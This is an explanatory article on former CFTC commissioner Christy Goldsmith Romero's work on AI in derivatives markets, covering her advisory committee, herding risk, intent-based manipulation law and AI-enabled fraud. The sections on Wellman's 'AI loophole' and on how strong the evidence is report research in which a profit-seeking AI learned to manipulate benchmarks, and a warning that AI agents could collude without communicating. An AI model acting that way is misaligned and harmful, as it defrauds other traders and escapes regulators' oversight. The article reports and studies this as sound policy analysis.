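# Christy Goldsmith Romero on AI risk and governance in financial markets

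## Her career, the CFTC and the Technology Advisory Committee

Christy Goldsmith Romero is an American lawyer and former financial regulator. From March 2022 to May 2025 she was a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives markets, where by her own account she led the agency's work on artificial intelligence. Her main claim about AI is that regulators must keep pace with it. "If the government doesn't keep pace with technology, the most vulnerable will suffer," she said in a farewell talk at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 27 May 2025, according to the transcript, *The Future of Financial Services Regulation* (2025).

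Two years earlier, Goldsmith Romero (2023) had been slightly more careful, telling state securities regulators in *Modernizing Investor Protection for the Digital Age* that it is "often" the most vulnerable who suffer. In both talks, she reasoned that officials have to make law and policy on new technology, that they usually understand it later than the firms that use it, and that outside experts can narrow that gap. Neither talk offered data on who gets hurt when regulators lag, so the claim is more useful as a reason for regulators to learn than as a forecast.

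### What the CFTC does, and what one commissioner can do

A derivative is a contract, such as a future or a swap, whose value depends on the price of something else, like oil, wheat or an interest rate. Aaron Klein, the Brookings economist who moderated the farewell talk, explained the use of derivatives with the example of a plane ticket. A traveller who books a Christmas flight in May pays a known price, although the airline does not yet know what fuel will cost in December. The airline can set its fares in May if it buys futures that fix its fuel at, say, $2.50 a gallon. If the market price rises to $3 by December, the contracts pay the airline about 50 cents a gallon, which cancels the extra cost. If the price falls to $2, the airline loses 50 cents a gallon on the contracts but saves the same amount on fuel.

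Farmers, energy producers and banks use these markets in the same way, so trouble in them can affect people who have never traded a future. The CFTC oversees the exchanges where the contracts trade, the clearinghouses that stand between buyer and seller, and the brokers and swap dealers who handle the business. All of these are its registered entities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees stocks and bonds, a division that Klein traced to an old political quarrel between farmers and bankers.

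Goldsmith Romero described the CFTC as "a principles-based organization". Under principles-based regulation, rules set outcomes, firms have some choice in how to meet them, and supervisors check what the firms have done. Klein raised the complaint that crypto companies prefer the CFTC because it is the softer regulator. She answered that the flexibility puts a burden on each company, and that the strength of the markets the CFTC supervises showed it was not an easy regulator.

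The commission has five seats and each commissioner has one vote, so no commissioner can issue a rule alone. Goldsmith Romero led the writing of the agency's first proposal to make banks and brokers prepare for cyberattacks. All five commissioners voted for it, but she left office before the agency had finished the rule. On AI, she would have had to persuade colleagues who favored other approaches. According to the transcript of a May 2024 meeting, the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee (TAC) "AI Day"* (2025), Commissioner Summer Mersinger warned that "intervention before investigation is a dangerous recipe for regulatory overreach", and Commissioner Caroline Pham preferred to start from the risk controls that firms already had.

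A commissioner acting alone can make speeches (always with the disclaimer that the views are her own), question registered entities, and sponsor an advisory committee. Goldsmith Romero did all three on AI, and the committee became her main way of working on the subject.

### From bank fraud to derivatives

She came to technology through enforcement work at the SEC, where she spent six years, first as a staff lawyer investigating securities violations and then as counsel to two chairs, Christopher Cox and Mary Schapiro. In the 2023 speech, she recalled that an investigation used to begin when a stock moved although the company had announced nothing. She would get the trading records from the exchange and try to work out who had known what. By 2023, she said, social media was one of the first places to look.

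In 2009 she joined the Treasury Department's Office of the Special Inspector General for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (SIGTARP). SIGTARP was both a law enforcement agency and the auditor of the program, which was the government's bailout after the 2008 financial crisis. President Obama appointed Goldsmith Romero to head SIGTARP in 2012, and she held the post for a decade.

Published figures for the office's results vary slightly. In a statement of 26 February 2025 announcing her retirement, the CFTC (2025) reported that SIGTARP had returned more than $11 billion to taxpayers and other victims, 27 times the investment in it. The statement also counted criminal charges against 465 defendants, among them 75 bankers and 121 people who had defrauded homeowners, all of whom went to prison, and civil charges against 25 entities. Three months later, in *Farewell Remarks By CFTC Commissioner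 Christy Goldsmith Romero*, Goldsmith Romero (2025) gave the same number of defendants but counted 76 bankers. Georgetown Law, in a profile current in 2026, puts the money at $11.4 billion. It matters more that these are totals for the whole office, that prosecutors elsewhere brought the cases its agents investigated, and that 465 is the number of people charged rather than convicted.

SIGTARP sent many executives of small and medium banks to prison, but Goldsmith Romero complained that it was very hard to prove criminal intent against senior people in large organisations, because the organisations shielded them from knowledge of wrongdoing. In October 2016 she asked Congress to make senior executives at the six largest bailed-out Wall Street banks certify every year that they had looked for crime and civil fraud in their firms and found none. Her later questions about AI were similarly about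 responsibility: who decided to use the system, who checked it, and who answers if it does harm.

In her farewell remarks, she gave three reasons for suggesting the CFTC when the Biden White House approached her, and AI was not among them. She had enjoyed being a market regulator, she was interested in the financial effects of climate change, and the CFTC was then the only regulator of cryptocurrency trading, which she had been teaching at two law schools. The Senate confirmed her unanimously, and she took office on 30 March 2022. Once there, she said, she broadened her focus from crypto to technology.

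### Reviving the committee

The Technology Advisory Committee (TAC) is a panel of outside experts that the CFTC created in 1999. It was inactive when the commission made Goldsmith Romero the committee's sponsor in May 2022. She reconstituted it that September.

The CFTC's *Renewal Charter of the Technology Advisory Committee* of August 2024 describes the committee's duties as "solely advisory", and only the commission can decide what to do with its advice. The committee has up to 40 members, who serve unpaid. The charter puts the cost of supporting it at about $170,787 a year, including a little under half of one employee's time. The committee's sponsor picks the chair unless a majority of commissioners objects, and must ensure that the advice reaches the commission.

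In her call for nominations, she asked for "diverse, independent, expert perspectives" and said that the financial industry's views, though valued, had "dominated too many discussions in the past" (CFTC, 2022). She did not mention AI in her statement. The AI specialists needed some persuading, and she recalled at Brookings that many of them had not known what the CFTC was.

For chair she chose Carole House, who had been a cybersecurity director at the White House National Security Council, and for vice chair Ari Redbord, formerly of the Justice and Treasury Departments and by then at TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency transactions. The people who mattered most for AI were these:

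- Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at Brookings, and Todd Smith, who ran data science at the National Futures Association, the derivatives industry's self-regulatory body. They co-chaired the subcommittee that handled AI.
- Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics.
- Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan with a 1988 doctorate in AI. He first appeared as a guest speaker in January 2024 and was a member by May.

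The committee also included people who could be expected to disagree. The exchange operators CME Group, ICE and Cboe had seats, and so did Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation. Crypto founders served alongside Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University. When she named the subcommittees in July 2023, Goldsmith Romero argued that different viewpoints lead to "better, and more lasting, advice", according to the CFTC's *Commissioner Goldsmith Romero Announces Technology Advisory Committee (TAC) Subcommittee Co-Chairs and Members* (2023). She said at Brookings that the commission's own decisions also tend to last when commissioners have argued over them, while the next majority tends to reverse party-line votes.

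In practice, the panel leaned towards crypto. The subcommittee on digital assets had 20 members and the one that covered AI had 13, and several people sat on both. Kitco News, in *CFTC appoints crypto execs to its Technology Advisory Committee* (2023), treated the new membership as a sign that the agency was opening up to the crypto sector. The subcommittee lists included no bank or swap dealer, so on AI the committee had more people who study or build the technology than people who run it inside a large trading business.

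### Four meetings

The revived committee first met on 22 March 2023. The CFTC's *Commissioner Goldsmith Romero Announces Technology Advisory Committee Meeting Agenda* (2023) lists AI last, with about an hour at the end of an afternoon devoted mainly to decentralised finance (crypto services that run on software without a central operator) and cybersecurity. Alan Mislove of the White House science office presented its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, Rossi spoke on responsible AI, and Tim Gallagher, a former FBI agent then at the consultancy Kroll, described AI-enabled cyberattacks. Goldsmith Romero introduced the subject with two paragraphs defining responsible AI in financial markets, then said that ChatGPT had written them word for word. In *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero at the Technology Advisory Committee* (2023), she said the definition seemed "pretty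 spot on" to her.

By the second meeting, on 18 July 2023, AI had moved to the top of the programme. Travis Hall of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, explained the agency's inquiry into AI accountability. Turner Lee spoke on responsible AI, and Dan Guido, who heads the security firm Trail of Bits, spoke on AI's effects on cybersecurity. In her opening statement, Goldsmith Romero distinguished generative AI from AI in general, as she continued to do afterwards. Predictive models had been used in finance for years, but generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, was new, and she thought some of its risks might not yet be known.

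On 8 January 2024 Elizabeth Kelly of the White House spoke to the committee about President Biden's executive order on AI, and Wellman then spoke about how AI could affect financial markets, including new ways of manipulating them. In her opening remarks, Goldsmith Romero asked the AI subcommittee to consider whether the CFTC should impose best-practice standards for AI and whether it needed new legal authority where existing law depends on human intent, according to the transcript in the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024). The members also adopted a report on decentralised finance that day, by 14 votes to none with five abstentions.

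The fourth meeting, on 2 May 2024, was "AI Day", and AI took up the whole afternoon. According to the CFTC's *Minutes of the May 2, 2024, Meeting* (2024), the outside speakers were:

- Sunayna Tuteja, chief innovation officer of the Federal Reserve Board, on the Fed's own experiments with generative AI
- Kirsten Wegner, chief executive of Modern Markets Initiative, on automated trading
- Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on its voluntary framework for managing AI risk

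Todd Conklin, a committee member and the Treasury's chief AI officer, presented a Treasury report on AI and cybersecurity. Turner Lee and Smith then presented their subcommittee's report on responsible AI, which the committee adopted 19 to 0 with one abstention. Sunil Cutinho, chief information officer of CME Group, made the sharpest criticism in the minutes. He found the report a bit confusing because it did not distinguish between AI as a discipline and generative AI as one product of it. Goldsmith Romero had made a similar distinction the previous July.

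The committee probably did not meet again while she was in office. On 28 March 2025, two months before she left, the CFTC's web page *Technology Advisory Committee* still listed AI Day as the latest meeting. The committee's 2024 charter had estimated at least one meeting a year.

### Departure and after

In June 2024, a month after AI Day, President Biden nominated Goldsmith Romero to chair the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Senate Banking Committee questioned her for more than two hours that summer, but the full Senate did not vote before the November election, and it returned the nomination in January 2025. She announced her retirement from the CFTC the next month and left at the end of May. At Brookings she said that she would have liked to do "a lot more on AI". She also worried about the CFTC, because further departures were about to reduce the five-member commission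 to one, with nobody to challenge the remaining member.

She now teaches at Georgetown Law, where her subjects include corporate law and the effect of AI, digital assets and other new technology on finance. She is also a nonresident senior fellow at the GeoEconomics Center of the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank. In January 2026, CFTC chairman Michael Selig relaunched her old committee as the Innovation Advisory Committee (Mondo Visione, *CFTC Chairman Selig Launches The CFTC Innovation Advisory Committee*, 2026).

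## Herding, market instability and manipulation by AI

Goldsmith Romero bases her concern about AI and market stability on a general argument about financial crises. She made that argument most fully in *Remarks of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero*, a speech to the Consumer Federation of America on 16 November 2023. Most of the speech was about crypto companies and the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, and she discussed AI only near the end.

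Goldsmith Romero started from the premise that ordinary people suffer when the financial system fails. She recalled the weekend in November 2008 when regulators rescued Citigroup, which handled more than $3 trillion in transactions a day. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told her old office, SIGTARP, that a Citigroup failure could have blocked access to cash machines and stopped many companies from issuing paychecks. She also quoted Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen as saying that families in the bottom half of the wealth distribution lost decades of gains in the crisis while those at the top lost little.

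She then cited Timothy Geithner, a former Treasury secretary, who said that nobody can judge what is systemic "until you know the nature of the shock". If he was right, regulators who wait to see which risk matters will act too late. Her recent example was the regional banks that failed in 2023. She traced their weakness partly to looser capital and liquidity requirements from 2018, which did no visible harm until the banks came under stress. So regulators should keep the whole system strong and make firms manage new risks before a crisis. The strongest version of this argument also appeals to fairness, because the households that bear the losses had no say in the risks.

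If nobody can identify a systemic risk in advance, that is a good argument for general protections such as capital, margin and limits on trading in a panic. It is a weaker argument for rules on AI, because nobody can then be sure that AI is a systemic risk. To argue from crises to rules on AI, Goldsmith Romero needed a reason to think that AI changes how markets fail.

Goldsmith Romero briefly made three points. A model depends on its data and assumptions. Because developing AI is expensive, many firms may end up depending on a few models or suppliers, which is concentration risk. And somebody has to decide that a system is fit to use, which she called a critical governance issue. She wanted strong governance wherever firms used AI for algorithmic trading, settlement, margin calls or collateral management. A margin call is a demand for more cash from a trader whose position is losing money.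 If a model sets the calls too low, the clearinghouse may be left with the loss when a trader defaults. If it raises them sharply while prices are falling, traders may have to sell.

The warning most often attributed to Goldsmith Romero, that AI could cause herding, came from Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. Press reports presented it as hers, but in the speech she credited Gensler with saying that heavy reliance on a few AI models could lead to herd behavior.

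### How herding works

Herding here means that many market participants make the same trades at the same time because their models are alike.

Suppose twenty firms hold 500 contracts each, and on any day each firm's model has a 10% chance of signaling a sale of all 500. The firms sell an average of 1,000 contracts a day (20 × 0.1 × 500), whether they use twenty different models or share one.

If twenty firms each use an independent model, no more than four sell on about 19 days in 20, so the market has to absorb at most 2,000 contracts on those days. If all twenty share one model, none of them sells on nine days out of ten, on average, and all of them sell at once on the other day. In a middle case, four suppliers each serve five firms.

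| Models in use | Average daily sales | Chance that 5,000 or more contracts are sold | Chance that all 10,000 are sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent models | 1,000 | About 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| Four models, five firms each | 1,000 | About 1 in 19 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One shared model | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

The middle row matters most in practice because a market can become fragile without a single dominant supplier. Going from twenty models to four makes a sale by half the market thousands of times more likely, though the chance that everyone sells hardly changes and remains small.

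The first wave of selling can also cause a second. As prices fall, traders with losing positions get margin calls, and some have to sell to raise cash. The falling prices are also new data for the models, which may produce more signals to sell. Economists call this feedback procyclical, meaning it pushes the market further in the direction it was already going.

The example assumes that firms with the same model place the same order at the same moment. Real firms would give a shared model different data, positions and risk limits, which would spread their orders out. But models from different suppliers may behave alike if they were trained on the same data. The number of suppliers is therefore only a rough guide to how closely firms will trade together.

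Concentration can hurt a market even without herding. If a supplier's service stops working, all its customers lose the tool at once, and some may be unable to trade or calculate their risks.

### The committee's findings on stability

In its May 2024 report, the CFTC committee warned that wide use of a few similar tools or data sources could lead to correlated trading strategies, which might set off or amplify a disruption. Dependence on a small number of AI vendors is the only risk in the committee's table that appears in all five areas of business it examined, from trading to back-office work.

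They were also concerned about flash crashes, in which prices plunge within minutes. When the CFTC asked for comments on AI, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen raised the best-known case, the crash of 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 600 points and then recovered, according to CCH's *How the CFTC is overseeing AI risks* (2024).

The committee's main example was Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In August 2012 Knight switched on a faulty trading algorithm, which placed about $7 billion of orders in more than 150 stocks in less than an hour. Knight lost $460 million and agreed to a takeover that December. The committee acknowledged that the algorithm did not use AI. The case is good evidence that automated trading can ruin a firm before anyone stops it, but it provides little evidence about herding because it involved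 one firm's mistake.

The committee's remedy for the Knight problem was to keep a human in the loop. Its members recognised that nobody can approve trades that take microseconds, so they suggested setting a limit. When a system reaches the limit, a supervisor gets an alert and has to override it by hand before trading continues. This seems practical, and it works as well for simple algorithms as for advanced ones.

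The finding most specific to generative AI was that firms might not fully understand or control their own trading strategies and risk programs. The committee cited the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the group of federal regulators that watches for system-wide threats. The council had observed that users of some generative models may not know which sources the model used for an answer or how it weighted them. If firms could not govern their data properly, the committee wrote, the CFTC "may have to propose some rules or guidance".

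Goldsmith Romero restated this more gently in her *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero* (2024) to another CFTC advisory committee on 10 December 2024, saying that the CFTC "may consider proposals". She may just have been paraphrasing loosely, but this wording requires less of the agency.

The committee did not estimate how likely these events were or how much damage they would do, and it had little basis for an estimate. Its members complained that they lacked direct knowledge of which registered entities used AI. Even when a firm disclosed that it used AI, they often could not tell what kind or for what purpose. They quoted a figure that 99% of financial services leaders had firms using AI "in some capacity" in 2023, which could mean anything from a customer chatbot to an autonomous trading system.

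### Wellman's "AI loophole"

Michael Wellman, the Michigan computer scientist on the committee, described research in which an AI learned to manipulate a financial benchmark even though its only goal was profit (*Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, 2023). Megan Shearer, then a doctoral student in his group, led the work, according to Michigan Engineering (2023).

A benchmark is a published figure, often calculated from recent trades, that determines what other contracts pay. A trader who holds many of those contracts can profit by making a few losing trades that move the benchmark, as long as the contracts gain more than the trades lose. The researchers used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favor those that earn a higher score. If the score is total profit, moving the benchmark is a way to raise it, so the program can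 learn to manipulate the benchmark even if nobody programmed it to or thought of doing so.

Wellman told the senators that much of the law on manipulation depends on intent, and that how it applied to an algorithm like this was unclear. He called this an example of an "AI loophole", because lawmakers wrote the rules assuming that people make the decisions. At a hearing that November, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, described the likely defense: "I had no intent, I simply told the tool to make money." Law360's *CFPB's Chopra Warns AI Could Spark Flash Crash, Bank Runs* (2023) reported that Rohit Chopra, then head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, agreed that intent-based standards would be "almost useless" for some uses of generative AI. Chopra pointed out that US law has long banned unfair and deceptive practices without always requiring proof of intent.

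The gap is probably narrower in derivatives markets than the word "loophole" suggests. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 covers reckless as well as intentional manipulation, so a firm that ignored clear signs of what its algorithm was doing could still be liable. It is less clear whether a firm would be liable if it saw no such signs, perhaps because it never checked.

Senators Warner and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* on 18 December 2023. Under the bill, anyone who deployed an AI model would be liable for its conduct as if they had acted themselves, and would be treated as having whatever state of mind the securities laws require. They could avoid liability by showing that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation, such as enforcing written policies designed for that purpose.

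This would shift the question from what the firm intended to how careful it was, which a court can examine more easily. The liability would also be broad, covering "any outcome" of using the model. The bill's effect would depend largely on what counts as a reasonable step, and it would change little if a policy manual were enough.

This bill prompted the request about legal authority that Goldsmith Romero made to the AI subcommittee three weeks later. In her *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero* (2024) of 8 January, she said that the CFTC "might need comparable authority". The bill proposed civil penalties of up to three times the usual amount, and only for violations that involved machine-manipulated media such as deepfakes, although she described it as providing for treble damages. Her point about authority was still sound, because the bill's liability clause covered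 only the securities laws, which the SEC enforces, and not the commodities law that governs most derivatives.

Neither effort has made much progress. The subcommittee's report described research by Wellman, who was a member, but none of its five recommendations named the intent problem. The closest was a general proposal that the CFTC look for gaps in its existing rules. The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing in January 2024, according to LegiScan's *US SB3554*, but the bill went no further before that Congress ended.

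Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), on 6 August 2026, and it went to the same committee. According to an unofficial summary, PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, the bill would require the SEC to write rules within 180 days on how brokers, dealers and other securities firms test, monitor and limit their AI. The bill's official record lists no citation to title 7 of the US Code, which contains the commodities law, so the new version probably does not give the CFTC the authority Goldsmith Romero had in mind either.

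### How strong the evidence is

Many officials have warned about herding, but few of their warnings are independent. Goldsmith Romero took hers from Gensler. Chopra told senators that AI could turn market "tremors into earthquakes", particularly if numerous firms relied on the same model, and Law360 noted that he was echoing Gensler. Todd Phillips, a law professor at Georgia State University, made the same point in *The Risks of Generative AI Agents to Financial Services* (2024) and cited a 2020 paper that Gensler co-wrote.

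In February 2025, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr raised the further possibility that AI agents told to maximise profits "may converge on strategies to maximize returns through coordinated market manipulation" (quoted in Fishman, 2025). Herding firms may all lose money, but colluding agents would each profit at other traders' expense. They might collude without communicating, which would leave investigators with no agreement to find.

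The evidence that a single system can learn to manipulate is better, because researchers have made it happen. Besides the Michigan work, Phillips cites a 2020 study by Takanobu Mizuta, who found that a self-learning AI learned manipulation as part of its best strategy, although its designer had not intended that. These results don't show how often this happens on real exchanges, where other traders adapt and regulators are watching.

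The problem is hard to measure in live markets because trading firms keep their methods secret. Wellman was confident that cutting-edge AI was already pervasive in trading, but told the Senate that nobody could determine exactly how widespread it was from public information. Staff of the Senate's homeland security committee later interviewed officials at the SEC, the CFTC and the Federal Reserve and concluded that regulators were falling behind on hedge funds' use of AI, according to Hedgeweek's *US Senate report warns of AI risks in hedge fund trading*.

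Secrecy may also reduce herding. A trading strategy usually earns less once others copy it, so a hedge fund has good reason to build a model unlike its rivals'. That reason is much weaker for a household or small company that buys a ready-made agent to manage its cash. Phillips was most concerned about herding among these customers. If their agents came from a few providers and reacted to the same news, they could pull deposits from a bank or sell an asset within moments of each other.

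Automated trading can also make markets work better. Wellman's group found that algorithmic market making, in which a program continuously offers to buy and sell, improved efficiency and could benefit investors, particularly in thin markets (those with few traders) where several market makers competed. In thick markets, however, it could take money from investors. The group also found that manipulation became weaker when manipulators changed their tactics to avoid detection, although Wellman would not promise that this would always hold. The effects of algorithmic market making therefore depend on the market, which is a reason to be wary of general claims that AI stabilises or destabilises trading.

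One of Wellman's remedies, the frequent batch auction, is not specific to AI. An exchange collects orders and matches them at fixed intervals, such as every half second, instead of continuously, so being a microsecond faster than everyone else is worth very little. He proposed this to end the race for speed rather than to prevent herding, and it would not stop twenty firms from selling in the same auction.

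### Whether existing controls are enough

Daniel Gorfine, who once ran the CFTC's innovation office, has argued that AI needs less new regulation than its critics suppose. At the same 2023 hearing as Wellman, he warned senators against "a singular focus on risk", according to The Well News' *Financial Experts Advise Lawmakers on Future for AI*. He also asked regulators to avoid hasty and speculative rules, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, a summary by the industry association SIFMA. Two years later Gorfine (2025) told a House panel that existing legal frameworks had long governed how financial firms adopt new technology, including AI.

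Goldsmith Romero's committee concluded that the CFTC's rules on risk management "likely" already covered many AI risks. Brokers must have policies for supervising and testing automated trading programs. Swap dealers must find and correct defects in their systems, and exchanges and clearinghouses must keep theirs reliable. A firm that repeated Knight's mistake with an AI model would have trouble arguing that no rule applied.

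These rules mostly apply to one firm at a time, but herding involves many firms at once. In the example above, twenty firms each sell 500 contracts. Each sale could be well within the firm's limits, with every risk manager doing their job properly, and the market would still have to absorb 10,000 contracts. An exchange can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but by then the selling has begun. To see the problem earlier, someone would have to know which firms relied on which models, and the committee found in 2024 that the CFTC did not have that information. I think this is the best argument for Goldsmith Romero's position, and it supports collecting information from firms more clearly than imposing new limits on what they may do.

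The question has become more pressing since she left office, because retail brokerage platforms have begun to let AI agents trade for customers. On 23 June 2026 eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee published a letter to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about the practice, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes, and what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors (Foster and Sherman, 2026).

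## Fraud, customer protection and regulators' own use of AI

Goldsmith Romero, who spent much of her career investigating fraud, described it as an old crime that technology makes bigger. In her September 2023 speech to state securities regulators, she said that geography used to limit con artists, until social media let them reach far more victims quickly and easily. She said regulators should use technology to catch con artists.

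Most of the tools Goldsmith Romero recommended were not AI. One was link analysis, which maps connections between people. An investigator loads names, companies, phone numbers and bank accounts into a database, and software draws lines between those that are connected. Suppose two people buy the same stock the day before a takeover, and one of them shares an address with a lawyer who worked on the deal. The investigator then knows whose phone records to request. She thought this could expose insider trading and traders working in concert. The map shows only that people know each other, so investigators still have to prove what they told each other.

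Investigators use blockchain tracing to follow cryptocurrency. Bitcoin's blockchain is a public record of every transfer, but it lists addresses, which are strings of characters, instead of names. An investigator follows the coins from one address to the next until they reach an exchange that has checked its customers' identities, then asks the exchange who owns the account.

She also valued social media as evidence, because posts can reveal intent, and as a way to warn the public about scams. She said a government account would have to be "interesting, catchy", and suggested having staff who were already good at social media run it.

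Goldsmith Romero mentioned AI as an enforcement tool only once, when she said that regulators "could also consider AI or other tools" to establish beneficial ownership. The beneficial owner is the person who owns or controls a company or account held in another name. A model could search filings, addresses and payments for signs that one person controls several shell companies.

Goldsmith Romero based these views on her decade running SIGTARP, where criminal investigators relied heavily on such tools. She argued that civil regulators should have them too, but gave no figures on how many cases investigators had solved with them.

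### A national fraud registry

The speech's main proposal was a National Financial Fraud Registry, which she first put forward in December 2019. It would be a single public website where anyone could check a person or company before investing. Each federal agency would enter its fraud convictions, sentences, civil fines and other resolved enforcement actions, and state and local agencies could join.

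SIGTARP had already built a small version for its own cases. It listed a case only after a conviction or civil fine, and gave the date. This was meant to protect defendants' right to due process, because an accusation in a public database could ruin someone a court later cleared.

Goldsmith Romero expected the registry to deter fraud because future customers would be able to find an offender's conviction. She said press releases did this badly because few people read them and the media often ignored the cases. She also expected the registry to help agencies recognize repeat offenders. These benefits are plausible, but she offered no evidence that SIGTARP's database had deterred anyone, and a registry of resolved cases cannot warn customers about a first offense.

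### Who counts as a retail customer

Goldsmith Romero also doubted that the warnings customers receive help them much. People who trade on their phones scroll past the disclosures and tap "accept", and courts have upheld agreements made that way. She wanted regulators to consider how firms deliver disclosures as well as their content, and thought the states might be better placed to act than the federal government.

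She put more effort into a legal definition of a retail customer, which the CFTC does not have. The agency instead uses what she called "this weird thing called non-eligible contract participant", according to the Brookings Institution transcript of her farewell talk. By her account, that category can include a hedge fund with up to $5 million and a person with $10 million, so it groups small professional funds with first-time traders.

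The gap mattered less when few ordinary people traded derivatives, but crypto and other new products have brought more of them in. Goldsmith Romero wanted protections like those she had known at the SEC, where retail investors get more than professionals do. She said only Congress could supply the definition. Senator Debbie Stabenow, who then chaired the Senate Agriculture Committee, raised the idea with the CFTC's chairman at a hearing, and he agreed the agency needed one. When Klein asked what she would have done differently in office, Goldsmith Romero said, before mentioning AI, that she wished she had spent more time on Capitol Hill pushing for the definition.

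At Brookings, she did not say how to distinguish retail customers from professional ones. Any definition Congress chose would mostly help customers of registered firms, and the people who run outright frauds often never register.

### False claims about AI, and fraud that uses it

Some fraudsters sell an AI system that does not exist or does not work, which regulators call AI washing. Others use AI to commit the fraud, for example by faking a face or a voice. Customers can often spot AI washing by asking whether the promised returns are possible, but that question does not help them detect a convincing imitation of a relative or a boss.

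In July 2023 Goldsmith Romero told her advisory committee that it was "easy to think of AI-enabled market manipulation, fraud, and cyber-attacks", but did not elaborate. The CFTC's Office of Customer Education and Outreach, rather than Goldsmith Romero, issued the detailed public warnings.

The office's January 2024 advisory was about AI washing. The CFTC warned that scammers were claiming their trading bots won every time or earned returns of tens of thousands of percent. It told customers that AI cannot predict the future or sudden market changes, and suggested checking how old a trading website was and running a reverse image search on the people behind it.

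The advisory's case study was Mirror Trading International (MTI), a South African company run by Cornelius Steynberg. Customers could put as little as $100 in bitcoin into a pool that supposedly used a trading bot and guaranteed at least 10% a month. At that rate, $100 becomes about $314 in a year and $3,090 in three. MTI was a Ponzi scheme because it did very little trading and could pay older customers only with bitcoin from newer ones. Steynberg showed customers fake accounts and balances, and paid them bonuses for recruiting friends.

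Between May 2018 and March 2021, MTI took at least 29,421 bitcoin from at least 23,000 people in the United States and thousands more abroad. A federal court in Texas entered a default judgment against Steynberg in April 2023, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders South African CEO to Pay Over $3.4 Billion* (2023). The court ordered him to pay $1,733,838,372 in restitution and a civil penalty of the same amount, the largest in the CFTC's history. In September, it ordered MTI to pay more than $1.7 billion in restitution, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders South African Company to Pay Over $1.7 Billion* (2023).

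The two restitution orders cover the same bitcoin, so adding them together would double-count it. The dollar value is based on the price at the end of March 2021, about $58,900 a coin, not the price when customers sent their bitcoin. It is also a poor guide to what victims will get back. MTI was in liquidation, Steynberg had been in detention in Brazil since December 2021, and the CFTC cautioned that victims might recover nothing.

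Calling this an AI case is also a stretch. In announcing both orders, the CFTC described the product as a supposed "bot" or software program. The closest thing to AI was MTI's own boast of "Advanced Intelligence Software". The agency's enforcement director quoted that phrase before calling the scheme "a classic form of fraud", and existing law was enough to deal with it.

Goldsmith Romero gave her registry speech four days after the CFTC announced the order against MTI, a case that shows how slowly a registry would list offenders. The agency sued in June 2022, more than a year after the scheme ended, and won its first judgment ten months later. A registry of resolved cases therefore could not have listed Steynberg until about two years after he stopped taking customers' money.

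The second advisory, which the CFTC (2025) announced on 19 March 2025, was about fraudsters who use generative AI. They can produce photos for fake dating profiles, forge identity and financial documents, and build websites that look like real trading platforms, according to the CFTC's *Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud*. AI also corrects the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to make foreign scammers easier to spot. Criminals can use a smartphone app to change their face during a live video call, so a call is no longer a reliable way to check who someone is.

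The office advised people to look for distorted hands and listen for odd inflections, advice that will become less useful as the tools improve. It also advised them never to send cryptocurrency or other assets to someone they know only online or by phone. That should stay useful for longer because it works however good the fake is.

Forged identities are also a problem for Goldsmith Romero's registry. Customers search it by name, so they would find nothing against a fraudster using a convincing false name.

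Neither advisory estimated how much people lose to deepfakes and similar deception. The January 2024 advisory put customers' losses in recent AI-washing cases at tens of millions of dollars, plus the bitcoin taken by MTI. *Building A Regulatory Framework for AI in Financial Markets* (Johnson, 2024) describes one impersonation case, in which a branch manager in Hong Kong transferred $35 million after a call from someone who had cloned a company director's voice. Total losses from such deception would be hard to estimate because victims often cannot tell whether the voice or photo that fooled them came from AI.

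### Johnson's case for heavier penalties

In the same February 2024 speech, Kristin Johnson, who served on the CFTC with Goldsmith Romero, called for the agency to consider heavier civil penalties for anyone who intentionally used AI to commit fraud, manipulate markets or evade its rules. She argued that offenders had to know the lure of new AI schemes would "not be worth the cost".

A reasonable argument for this is that if AI lets one person deceive thousands of people cheaply, a penalty that used to deter fraud may no longer be enough. But a penalty only deters people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. Steynberg already could not pay the restitution he owed, so the record fine against him probably added little.

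The wording would also affect who faced the heavier penalty. A penalty for *using* AI might not have applied to MTI, which pretended to have a sophisticated bot, but could apply to a small-time swindler who used a chatbot to correct his emails. Johnson's proposal covered intentional misuse, so it would not apply to a trading system that learned to manipulate a market without anyone intending it.

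She also proposed an inter-agency task force with a scope well beyond fraud. Eight financial regulators, including the CFTC, the SEC and the Federal Reserve, would help develop guidelines and best practices for AI across the industry. Fraud was one area where cooperation might help. Johnson (2025), in *Opening Remarks of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson at GAIM Ops AI Summit*, cited a Treasury finding that large institutions have much more of their own data for training anti-fraud models than smaller ones do.

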